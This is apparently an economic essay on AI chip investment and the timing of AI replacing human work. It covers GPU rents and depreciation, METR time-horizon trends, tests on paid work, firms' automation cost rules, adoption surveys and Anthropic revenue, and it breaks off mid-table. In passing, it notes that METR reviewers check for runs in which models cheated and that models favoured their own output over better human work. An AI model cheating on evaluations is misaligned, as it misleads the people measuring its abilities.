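Rental prices since he wrote in April have contradicted his figures. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported one-year H100 contracts 40 percent above their October 2025 low. The hourly rent for an H100 was $3.28 by 7 September, up 22 percent in a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). In mid-October, transactions averaged $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). H100 rents rose again in the last week of November, and the newer B200 reached $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

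Brightman assumes that an owner rents out a chip 60 percent of the time. At $1 an hour, that brings in about $5,300 a year, and at $2.74 it brings in $14,400. If the chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 (a round number), five-year depreciation is $8,000 a year, which the higher rent covers comfortably but the lower one does not.

One reason buyers pay so much for four-year-old chips is that running models creates work for chips no longer good enough to train the best ones. SiliconANGLE described this in November 2025 as a cascade: a chip trains large models for two years, runs models that answer users in real time for two more, and then handles batch jobs that can wait. The investment research firm Alpine Macro made a similar point in a note reported by Fortune (2025). *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, which sells data on chip rents, adds that open-weight models,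 which anyone can download and run, complete a task for about a fifth of the cost of comparable closed models, and that demand for them helps keep older chips useful.

In practice, work does not always move to the newest chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that some very large models run best on the newest racks, while the H100 can still offer the best value for some training. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for A100 chips, which date from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

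The sceptics' weakest argument is that chips wear out quickly. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), gives a useful life of one to three years and attributes this to wear as well as obsolescence. But Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites a research cluster that replaced 0.36 percent of its A100s and 0.82 percent of its H100s a year. Google and Microsoft kept older Nvidia chips in their clouds for seven to nine years. Zeoli, an investor, nevertheless thinks a chip earns most of its money early, which equal yearly depreciation does not reflect.

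Resale prices are better evidence for the sceptics. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running language models on second-hand chips, tracked listings on eBay. By March 2026 an A100 sold for $1,900, down 84 percent from its launch price, and a V100 from 2018 sold for $60, down more than 99 percent. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that the used market is thin because a buyer needs power, cooling and expertise, and the firms that have those are mostly the ones selling. It argues that old chips will find buyers, but at prices too low to support a useful life of five or six years.

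Rajgopal distinguishes a chip's value in use from its exit value, which is what it would sell for. An A100 in a working data centre with a customer can earn far more than its resale price, because the buyer of a loose chip has to supply the data centre and the customer. Owners who keep their chips busy can therefore use them for five or six years, but those who have to sell, perhaps because their customers have left, recover very little.

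Power shortages can either hasten or delay the replacement of old chips. Brightman argues that an old chip is a liability at a site that cannot get more electricity, because a newer chip would do far more computing with the same power. Tom's Hardware cites power constraints, along with older buildings, as a reason that old chips stay profitable. Both could be true at different sites. A building that can cool the newest racks has good reason to replace its old chips, while one that cannot may have no better use for its power than running its A100s.

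The high rents of 2026 therefore support a five- or six-year life, but only while computing is scarce. Lee and Greenbaum conclude nearly the same from A100 and H100 rents, which suggest a life of five to six years or more but could simply reflect the extreme shortage. Chip life and the arrival date are probably linked, because if replacement comes late and demand weakens, customers are likely to give up the oldest and least efficient chips first. A buyer who is wrong about the date may then also be wrong about how long the chips last. In the example, a ten-year wait with three-year chips loses $26 billion instead of $18 billion.

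### Better algorithms and the price of AI work

An installed chip can do more work each year without any change to the hardware. Alpine Macro estimates that software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Developers also find ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

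Suppose, for simplicity, that this whole gain applied to running models. A campus that could do the work of 100,000 people this year could do the work of 600,000 next year with the same chips. Its owner would earn six times as much if no other campus improved. But other owners get better algorithms too, so the supply of AI work rises everywhere and its price falls. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for a given quality, the price of AI output falls by about 70 percent a year. The decline comes mainly from new models that offer more for the money, as sellers seldom cut the prices of existing ones.

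A campus's revenue is the amount of work it sells multiplied by the price, so if the price falls by 70 percent, it has to sell 3.3 times as much work to earn the same. Under the earlier assumptions, it needed to replace 900,000 jobs at $100,000 each, with sellers keeping 20 percent of the saving. If the price falls by 70 percent and wages do not change, the sellers' share drops to 6 percent and the campus needs to replace three million jobs. Its chips may well be able to do that much work, but it is less certain that enough customers will buy it.

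So far, demand for AI seems to have grown faster than efficiency. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026. Its revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year on sale, despite the falling price. OpenRouter is a small part of the market and has grown faster than the largest developers, but rising rents for H100 chips also suggest that demand has outgrown efficiency.

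The date when AI replaces human work affects whether demand for AI work keeps up with improvements in algorithms. Cheaper AI work makes replacement come sooner, because a task that costs more to automate than to pay a person for this year may cost less to automate next year. If firms then hand over work about as fast as the algorithms improve, chips stay busy and their owners benefit. But if firms take ten years to reorganize, prices fall well before demand grows. If the price of a given piece of AI work fell 70 percent a year for five years, it would drop by more than 99 percent in total, and chip owners would need over 400 times as much work to earn the same.

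New chips put owners of old ones at a disadvantage. Better algorithms can help owners of both, but better hardware helps only those who buy it. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips now produce 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier models as the previous generation, which includes the H100, did a year earlier. That figure combines hardware and software gains. As more Blackwells come into use, the price of AI work moves towards the cost of doing it on those chips.

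In the example, the campus earns a steady $18 billion a year after arrival. If competition cuts that by a fifth each year, to $14.4 billion and then $11.5 billion, the NPV of arrival in two years falls from $6 billion to about zero. A two-year wait is then profitable only if the value of the buildings is counted or demand grows fast enough to keep earnings up.

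## Estimating the date from tests of AI on work tasks

A buyer who has to choose between the two-year plan and the ten-year plan needs some estimate of the date. The most direct method is to give AI models the kind of work that employers pay for, record how much of it they can do, and project the trend forward. It has five steps:

1. List the tasks that make up an occupation.
2. Test AI models on those tasks, or on similar ones.
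3. Fit a trend to the results of successive models.
4. Extend the trend to a threshold that seems high enough for replacement.
5. Convert that level of ability into paid hours that firms no longer need.

The well-known charts cover the third and fourth steps. The second and fifth cause most of the trouble, because the tasks that are easy to test differ from the ones people spend most of their working day on, and because a capable model does not by itself reduce anyone's working hours.

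### Exposure scores

For the first step, researchers usually start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes nearly 19,000 tasks in about 1,000 occupations. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues, whom Tawil cites, scored these tasks for exposure to language models. People and GPT-4 used the task descriptions to judge whether a language model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. An occupation's exposure is roughly the share of its tasks that meet this standard.

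These scores don't indicate when AI will replace human work. Nobody ran a model on the tasks, so there are no results over time to extrapolate, and some of the software the judges had in mind did not exist yet. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, treat exposure, adoption, task reassignment and changes in employment as separate stages. Two occupations with the same score could lose jobs ten years apart, or one might never lose any.

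### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

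METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own test runs. An AI agent, a model that can use tools over many steps, then attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.

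METR then fits a curve of success against task length, which amounts to:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

A model has a one in two chance of completing a task as long as its 50 percent horizon, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours at 50 percent success and just over one hour at 80 percent. These figures imply a k of about 0.53, a very gentle slope. On the same curve, the model would reach 90 percent only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could swing the result.

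The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. When GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 50 percent horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The February estimate for Opus 4.6 was higher, but METR (2026) then fixed a modelling mistake, and the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.6 could do so many of the tasks that the 95 percent confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that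 its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, uses much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with a little over six months from 2019 to 2025. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier five-hour one.

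Two statistical checks support the trend in horizons more than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those timings as large as the ordinary difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains, so some of the progress of 2023 and 2024 was easier than the chart suggests. This cannot explain the recent speed, because the leading models' horizons are now well past 30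 minutes and are doubling faster than before.

### From a few hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. The extrapolation needs two formulas:

> doublings needed = log₂(target ÷ current horizon)
>
> waiting time = doublings needed × doubling time

Going from five hours to 167 is a 33-fold increase, or 5.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 18 months. At seven months per doubling, which is close to the older trend, it takes about 35 months. Counting from the release of Claude Opus 4.5, AI would reach the threshold in spring 2027 at the faster rate or late 2028 at the slower one.

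The leading models have since covered more than half of that distance. Going from about five hours to about 40 in a year is three doublings, or about one every four months. The table also starts from that newer figure and from two stricter measures. The last row is an estimate for tasks that OpenAI's employees gave to its models.

| Starting point | Horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
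|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 50 percent success, late 2025 | 5 hours | 5.1 | Spring 2027 | Late 2028 |
| METR, 50 percent, November 2026 | 40 hours | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| METR, 80 percent, February 2026 | 1 hour | 7.3 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| OpenAI staff tasks, 80 percent, October 2026 | 16 minutes | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

The dates range from about half a year to more than five years away, and all assume that the doubling continues. METR sees no sign of it slowing, but has only a few years of data. The choice of tasks and success rate moves the date by years, while a measurement error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon (1.2 doublings) moves it by four to eight months.

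The last row comes from a dispute that began in November. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. According to Faisal, Naam puts the 80 percent success horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates did. If he is right, even the dates in the last row are too early.

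His comparison has weaknesses, some of which he discusses. The METR-style figures are inferred from the models' scores on a general capability index, and some of the tasks that staff assign may be impossible. Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80 percent horizon. If 15 percent of requests fail at any length, perhaps because they are vague or the data they need does not exist, the model can fail only another 5 percent before its success rate drops below 80 percent, so its horizon will look short even if it is very capable. Still, vague requests are part of real work, and OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

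### Tests on paid work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with no background could do in two hours. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Several groups have therefore tried to test AI on work that somebody paid for.

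OpenAI's GDPval, launched in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or making an engineering drawing, and supplied the files needed. Other professionals compared the AI's version with an expert's without knowing which was which. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, but that AI's economic effects remained muted. OpenAI reported no GDPval result when it released GPT-6 Astra in the autumn, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

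The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, produced nearly the opposite result. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. That score is more than a year old and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the best models on GDPval were already close to the experts that same autumn.

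The difference comes mostly from what the tests require. In GDPval, the model receives everything it needs, and graders choose the better of two documents. A Remote Labor Index project often takes a freelancer several days and produces a set of files, perhaps including 3D models or sound, that have to work together. One serious fault is enough for a client to reject it.

Epoch AI ran a third kind of test, using tasks that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results for six recent models, graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models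 tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work, which matters to firms that hope to have AI check AI.

Epoch is a small research group, and its staff may have higher standards than most employers. A firm that needs routine reports might accept work at 82 percent of this standard, particularly at a much lower price. But this test resembles a manager's decision about whether to use the result more closely than the others do.

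METR's November update includes similar tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier was clearly below it. But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, which give too few grades to estimate a doubling time, so the method cannot yet reach its third step for this part of knowledge work.

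### When a firm switches to AI

Suppose a model can do a task to the required standard, at least some of the time. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, give the rule for what a cost-minimising firm does next. Put simply, it uses AI when:

> computing cost + (wage × hours of review and correction) < wage × hours a person would need

Both sides refer to one acceptable result, so the computing cost includes failed attempts and retries.

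Take a task that occupies an employee for one hour. If the employee's pay is about $100,000 a year, an hour costs the firm roughly $60 once it has paid taxes and benefits, or $1 a minute. An attempt by AI costs $2 in computing, and a colleague spends 12 minutes checking it, so trying costs $14. If the attempt fails, a person does the task from the beginning. (The firm could retry, but as GPT-5's results show, a model that fails a task once often fails it every time.)

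| Chance that AI succeeds | AI and checking | Redoing failures | Total cost | Paid minutes still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | $14 | $3 | $17 | 15 |
| 80 percent | $14 | $12 | $26 | 24 |
| 50 percent | $14 | $30 | $44 | 42 |
| 20 percent | $14 | $48 | $62 | 60 |

The employee alone costs $60, so AI is worth trying once it succeeds more than about 23 percent of the time. A model at its 50 percent horizon therefore already saves money here, but it removes only 30 percent of the paid time. At 20 percent success, the firm needs as many paid minutes as before, even if computing is free.

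At 80 percent success the firm saves $36 of wages, which is the most an AI seller could charge before the firm went back to using people. At $2 the seller's capture share is under 6 percent. The seller would have to charge $7.20 to reach the 20 percent in the campus example.

Under this rule, the disagreement over horizons appears to matter less. On the gentle curve fitted to Opus 4.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 88 percent of one-hour tasks. If real work had a curve of the same shape, a model with Naam's 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes would complete about 67 percent. The costs would be $21 and $34, so AI would be cheaper than human work in both cases.

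If the colleague needs 40 minutes to check the work instead of 12, the task costs $62 with AI at 67 percent success, and the employee becomes cheaper. Reviewers can check a program quickly if it comes with good tests, but they may have to redo much of a market analysis to check it. Falling computing prices barely reduce the cost of tasks like that, because almost all of the cost is wages.

Errors that the reviewer misses add another cost, which test scores seldom include. If one finished AI task in 200 contains a mistake that costs the firm $10,000, the average cost per task rises by $50, from $26 to $76 at 80 percent success. If people make the same mistake once in 1,000 tasks, their cost rises to $70, slightly less than the AI's. METR's six runs per task are too few to reliably detect a fault that occurs once in 200. Banerjee and colleagues include such risks in the comparison and separate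 an AI's reliability risk from its compliance and reputational risks.

In the basic version of their model, the cheapest option gets the whole task, so a small change in cost can move all of it at once. In the example, if the AI's error rate fell from one in 200 to one in 250, its cost would drop to $66 and the firm would switch to it. AI could therefore improve steadily for several years with no visible replacement of workers, then replace them rapidly in that task. Extrapolating a trend would give little warning of the year when this happens.

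A firm also has to pay to connect AI to its systems and procedures, and Esposito and Zhang note that the discounted savings must cover fixed costs like this. If the connection costs $300,000 and each task saves $34, a firm with 10,000 tasks a year recovers the money in under a year. A firm with 1,000 tasks a year needs almost nine years, by which time it will probably have replaced the system.

In Esposito and Zhang's model, more demand for chips raises the price of computing, so people take back tasks that were barely worth automating. A shortage like that of 2026 therefore delays some replacement while enriching the owners of chips. The long-run effect on paid hours depends heavily on how quickly efficiency improves. In their simulations, a sudden gain in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once, but the same gain spread over seven years lowers them by only a quarter of a percent,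 because firms have time to expand and new products arrive.

### Why a firm may automate only part of a task

In the example, AI either completes a task or fails it. Often a firm can choose how much of a task to automate, and Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that the cheapest share is frequently well below 100%. Greater accuracy takes more data, a larger model or more training, each with diminishing returns, so near-perfect accuracy can cost many times as much as good accuracy.

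Consider a task on which a firm spends $100,000 a year in wages, with invented costs for three levels of automation:

| Share of the work AI does | Yearly cost of AI | Wages saved | Net saving | Net saving if 20 firms share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | $10,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 | $69,500 |
| 90 percent | $25,000 | $90,000 | $65,000 | $88,750 |
| 99 percent | $120,000 | $99,000 | -$21,000 | $93,000 |

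A firm on its own stops at 90 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent would save $9,000 in wages but cost $95,000, so the firm keeps someone for the remaining work even though AI could do nearly all of it. If 20 firms share one system, the cost to each falls enough that 99 percent becomes the best choice.

Li and colleagues estimated these costs for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, asked 3,778 workers and experts how accurately each task must be done, and compared the cost of a system that accurate with the wages paid for the task. A single firm would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply when one system serves every firm in the economy.

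The 11 percent probably understates what is possible with language models. Developers already spread the cost of a general model over millions of customers, so knowledge work is closer to the table's last column than to a firm training its own system. Prices also keep falling. Li and colleagues still expect partial automation to last, because the last part of automating a task will always cost more than the earlier parts. Even if they are right, that may not protect many jobs. If AI does 90 percent of a task and a person does the rest, the firm has still replaced most of the paid time, provided it can combine the remaining work into fewer jobs.

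### Tasks that hold up the rest, and work outside software

Most of the evidence of fast progress comes from software, where a computer can check the answer. Developers use such checks in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results and has driven much of the gain in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where nobody can define success or where results take months to appear. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons themselves differ widely, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

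Epoch AI reports that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require an agent to look at a screen and use a computer as a person does than on coding tasks. Both have been growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at that rate computer use is about three years behind coding. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the lag would shrink to between a year and a half and two years. Either way, a date taken from coding tests is too early for any job that consists largely of using other people's software.

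A weak skill can hold up a whole job. In February, a researcher writing for Epoch AI tried to hand three parts of their work to AI. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model, but with wrong numbers and missing features. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still needed a complete rewrite after about 40 comments. The third task, copying a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site, takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent moved the text but made up the footnotes. The researcher found writing the article easier than building the web page, but expected AI to master the writing later than the web page building.

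The researcher gave AI an even chance of doing the web page on its first try by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. The horizon has since grown faster than the forecast assumed, which was one-day tasks by the end of 2026, and METR now reports week-long ones. But in November no model met Epoch's standard on its staff's tasks, so the faster growth had not produced a model that Epoch would treat as an employee.

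The researcher expects to lose the job later than the last of those dates. As AI takes over one task, the person moves to whatever still limits the work. For example, if AI writes better interview questions for Epoch's podcast, the scarce skill becomes asking a good follow-up during the conversation. These obstacles are hard to list in advance, so forecasts that reduce a job to a few named tasks tend to be too early. The researcher expects AI to do large chunks of the job between 2027 and 2029 and all of it a handful of years later, by which time many of the chips now on order will have reached the end of their useful lives.

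## Estimating the date from adoption and revenue

Tests measure what a model can do, but firms may take years to use it. Some forecasters therefore start from diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households once it is available. They track how many firms use AI, or how much firms pay for it, and extend the trend. These data reflect obstacles that tests leave out, such as security reviews and untrained staff. But very different curves fit the first few years of data about equally well.

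### The diffusion curve

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. At first few firms use the technology, so few others see it work. Uptake speeds up as users become common, then slows once most of the firms that could benefit already have it. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

> share using it = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(-speed × (year - midpoint)))

The ceiling is the share of firms that will ever use the technology. The midpoint is the year when use reaches half the ceiling, which is also when it grows fastest. The speed sets how steep the curve is. The easiest quantity to work with is the ratio of firms that have adopted to firms that still will, or share ÷ (ceiling - share), because on a logistic curve this ratio grows by the same factor every year.

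Suppose the share of firms using AI rises from 10 to 20 percent in a year, and the ratio of firms that have adopted to firms that will adopt later keeps growing at the same rate. If every firm will eventually adopt, the ratio rises from 10/90 to 20/80, a 2.25-fold increase. At 80 percent use the ratio is 4, or 16 times higher than at 20 percent, and reaching it takes another 3.4 years. If only half of firms will ever adopt, the ratio rises from 10/40 to 20/30, a 2.67-fold increase. Use then reaches 40 percent after another 1.8 years and levels off near 50 percent.

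| Year | Use if the ceiling is 100 percent | Use if the ceiling is 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 36 | 32 |
| 4 | 56 | 41 |
| 5 | 74 | 46 |
| 6 | 86 | 49 |

At year 2, nobody could use the data to tell these curves apart. A year later they differ by four points, which a small change in a survey question could hide. The ceiling can also move, since a better model may be useful to firms that had no use for the last one.

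### How many firms use AI

The longest official series comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each firm is surveyed once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The panel represents nearly all American businesses with employees, apart from farms, railways and a few other groups.

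The Bureau first asked whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share of firms that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent. Under the broader question, it rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order. The change seems to have made little difference, since the next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent.

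Both wordings give a speed of about 0.5 a year if the ceiling is 100 percent. At that speed, use would reach 80 percent around the end of 2031. With a ceiling of 50 percent, the same data put use at 40 percent around the end of 2028, with little growth after that. If the fit starts in May 2026, when growth picked up, use would reach 80 percent earlier, in spring 2030. The change of wording in 2025 had about as large an effect, because it raised measured use from 10 to 18 percent, an increase that would otherwise have taken about 16 months.

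Firms' plans are a good guide to AI use over short periods. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9 percent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June was in line with this. The following winter, firms' answers implied that 22 percent would be using AI by mid-2026, and the late June figure was 21.7 percent. However, a data centre takes much longer than six months to build.

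*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with two far higher counts. Ramp, a business payments company, found that 55.9 percent of the firms in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but the data cover only about 85,000 firms that use Ramp. McKinsey, the consulting firm, surveyed 1,719 people and found regular AI use at nearly nine in ten organisations. More than a third of the respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

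Firm size explains part of the gap. In Willison's chart of the Census data, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper on a special supplement to the survey, reports a rate of 18 percent for November 2025 to January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is more useful for estimating replacement, because large firms employ more of the people whose work AI might do.

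### Having a tool, using it often and handing over whole tasks

All these figures count a firm as a user even if only one employee asks a chatbot to improve an email. To replace human work, a firm has to use the tool often and then give it whole tasks that people used to do for pay.

Most firms that have AI still seem to use it lightly. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the Census supplement, 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

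Near the end of 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 financial executives about AI spending for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), using two surveys that covered 48 states and every major industry outside farming and government. The median large firm, with at least 500 employees, expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median small firm $12,500. Most of the money went to subscriptions, other services and training. Median spending per employee was $258 at large firms and $357 at small ones.

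In the campus example, a seller earned $20,000 a year for each job it replaced. At that price, a firm that spent its whole AI budget of $357 per employee on replacement could replace one job in 56. It could replace more if sellers captured less of the saving, but most firms' AI budgets would still be far too small to replace a fifth of knowledge work.

There is less evidence on whether AI is taking over whole tasks. In the Census supplement, 66 percent of the firms using AI said they used it only to assist with tasks. So at most about a third of users, or about 6 percent of all firms, might have handed some tasks over completely. Only 2 percent of firms reported AI-related job cuts. These cuts were associated with using AI in many functions and with spending on operations, but not separately with employees' own use of AI for their tasks.

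Baslandze and colleagues found more replacement when they asked executives to describe in their own words which roles or responsibilities AI had replaced or would replace. About 44 percent named at least one, 50 percent said AI would replace none, and 6 percent were unsure. The 44 percent includes plans as well as changes already made, and a role can lose some of its duties without any job disappearing.

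Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use its Claude models. It separates delegation, where a person hands Claude a task to complete, from collaboration, where they work through the task with it. This is close to the distinction between replacing workers and assisting them, but the index covers only one company's customers, and some delegated tasks are ones nobody was paid to do before.

Anthropic's staff are probably among the heaviest users of AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, so AI isn't necessarily doing six-sevenths of the work. People now limit how much the agents get done. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez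 (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

The surveys therefore measure the wrong thing for dating replacement, and nobody has published a long series on the share of firms that delegate whole tasks to AI. As a rough illustration, suppose that 6 percent of firms were doing so at the end of 2025 and that every firm eventually will. Half of firms would reach that stage in spring 2031 at the speed of the Census series, or in spring 2029 at the speed of the worked example. These dates count a firm once it hands over a single task, so the date for a fifth of knowledge work could be considerably later.

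### Revenue as a measure of diffusion

Revenue reflects how much each customer uses AI, which a count of firms does not, because a customer that uses AI ten times as much usually pays more. Anthropic's revenue is the best documented, because the company had to publish its accounts to list its shares.

*AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) gives the yearly figures from the filing. The private-company research firm Sacra gives the quarterly figures for 2026 and estimates annualised revenue for July and October. The earlier annualised figures come from *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group. Annualised revenue, or the run rate, is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, it is much higher than revenue over the previous twelve months.

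| Period | Booked revenue | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $87 million (January 2024) |
| 2024 | $386 million | $1 billion (December) |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $9 billion (end of year) |
| 2026, first quarter | $4.7 billion | $19 billion (March) |
| 2026, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $47 billion (late May) |
| 2026, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $65 billion (July) |
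| 2026, October | | $80 billion |

Anthropic's booked revenue grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, 13 times the figure a year earlier, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The share of American firms using AI rose by only about 40% between November 2025 and October 2026, so most of the growth must have come from customers spending more or switching from rivals.

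Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calculated in February that if tenfold annual growth continued, the company's annualised revenue would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. He was not predicting this, and said he expected growth to slow somewhat during the year. If a job costs $100,000 a year and the AI company captures 20 percent of that, $1 trillion in annual revenue would correspond to the work of 50 million people.

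Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Tenfold growth over a year requires about 78 percent a quarter. The table starts from $80 billion at the end of October and projects growth at three rates.

| Rate | Growth over a year | Anthropic reaches $1 trillion |
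|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, roughly as in 2023-2025 | 10 times | December 2027 |
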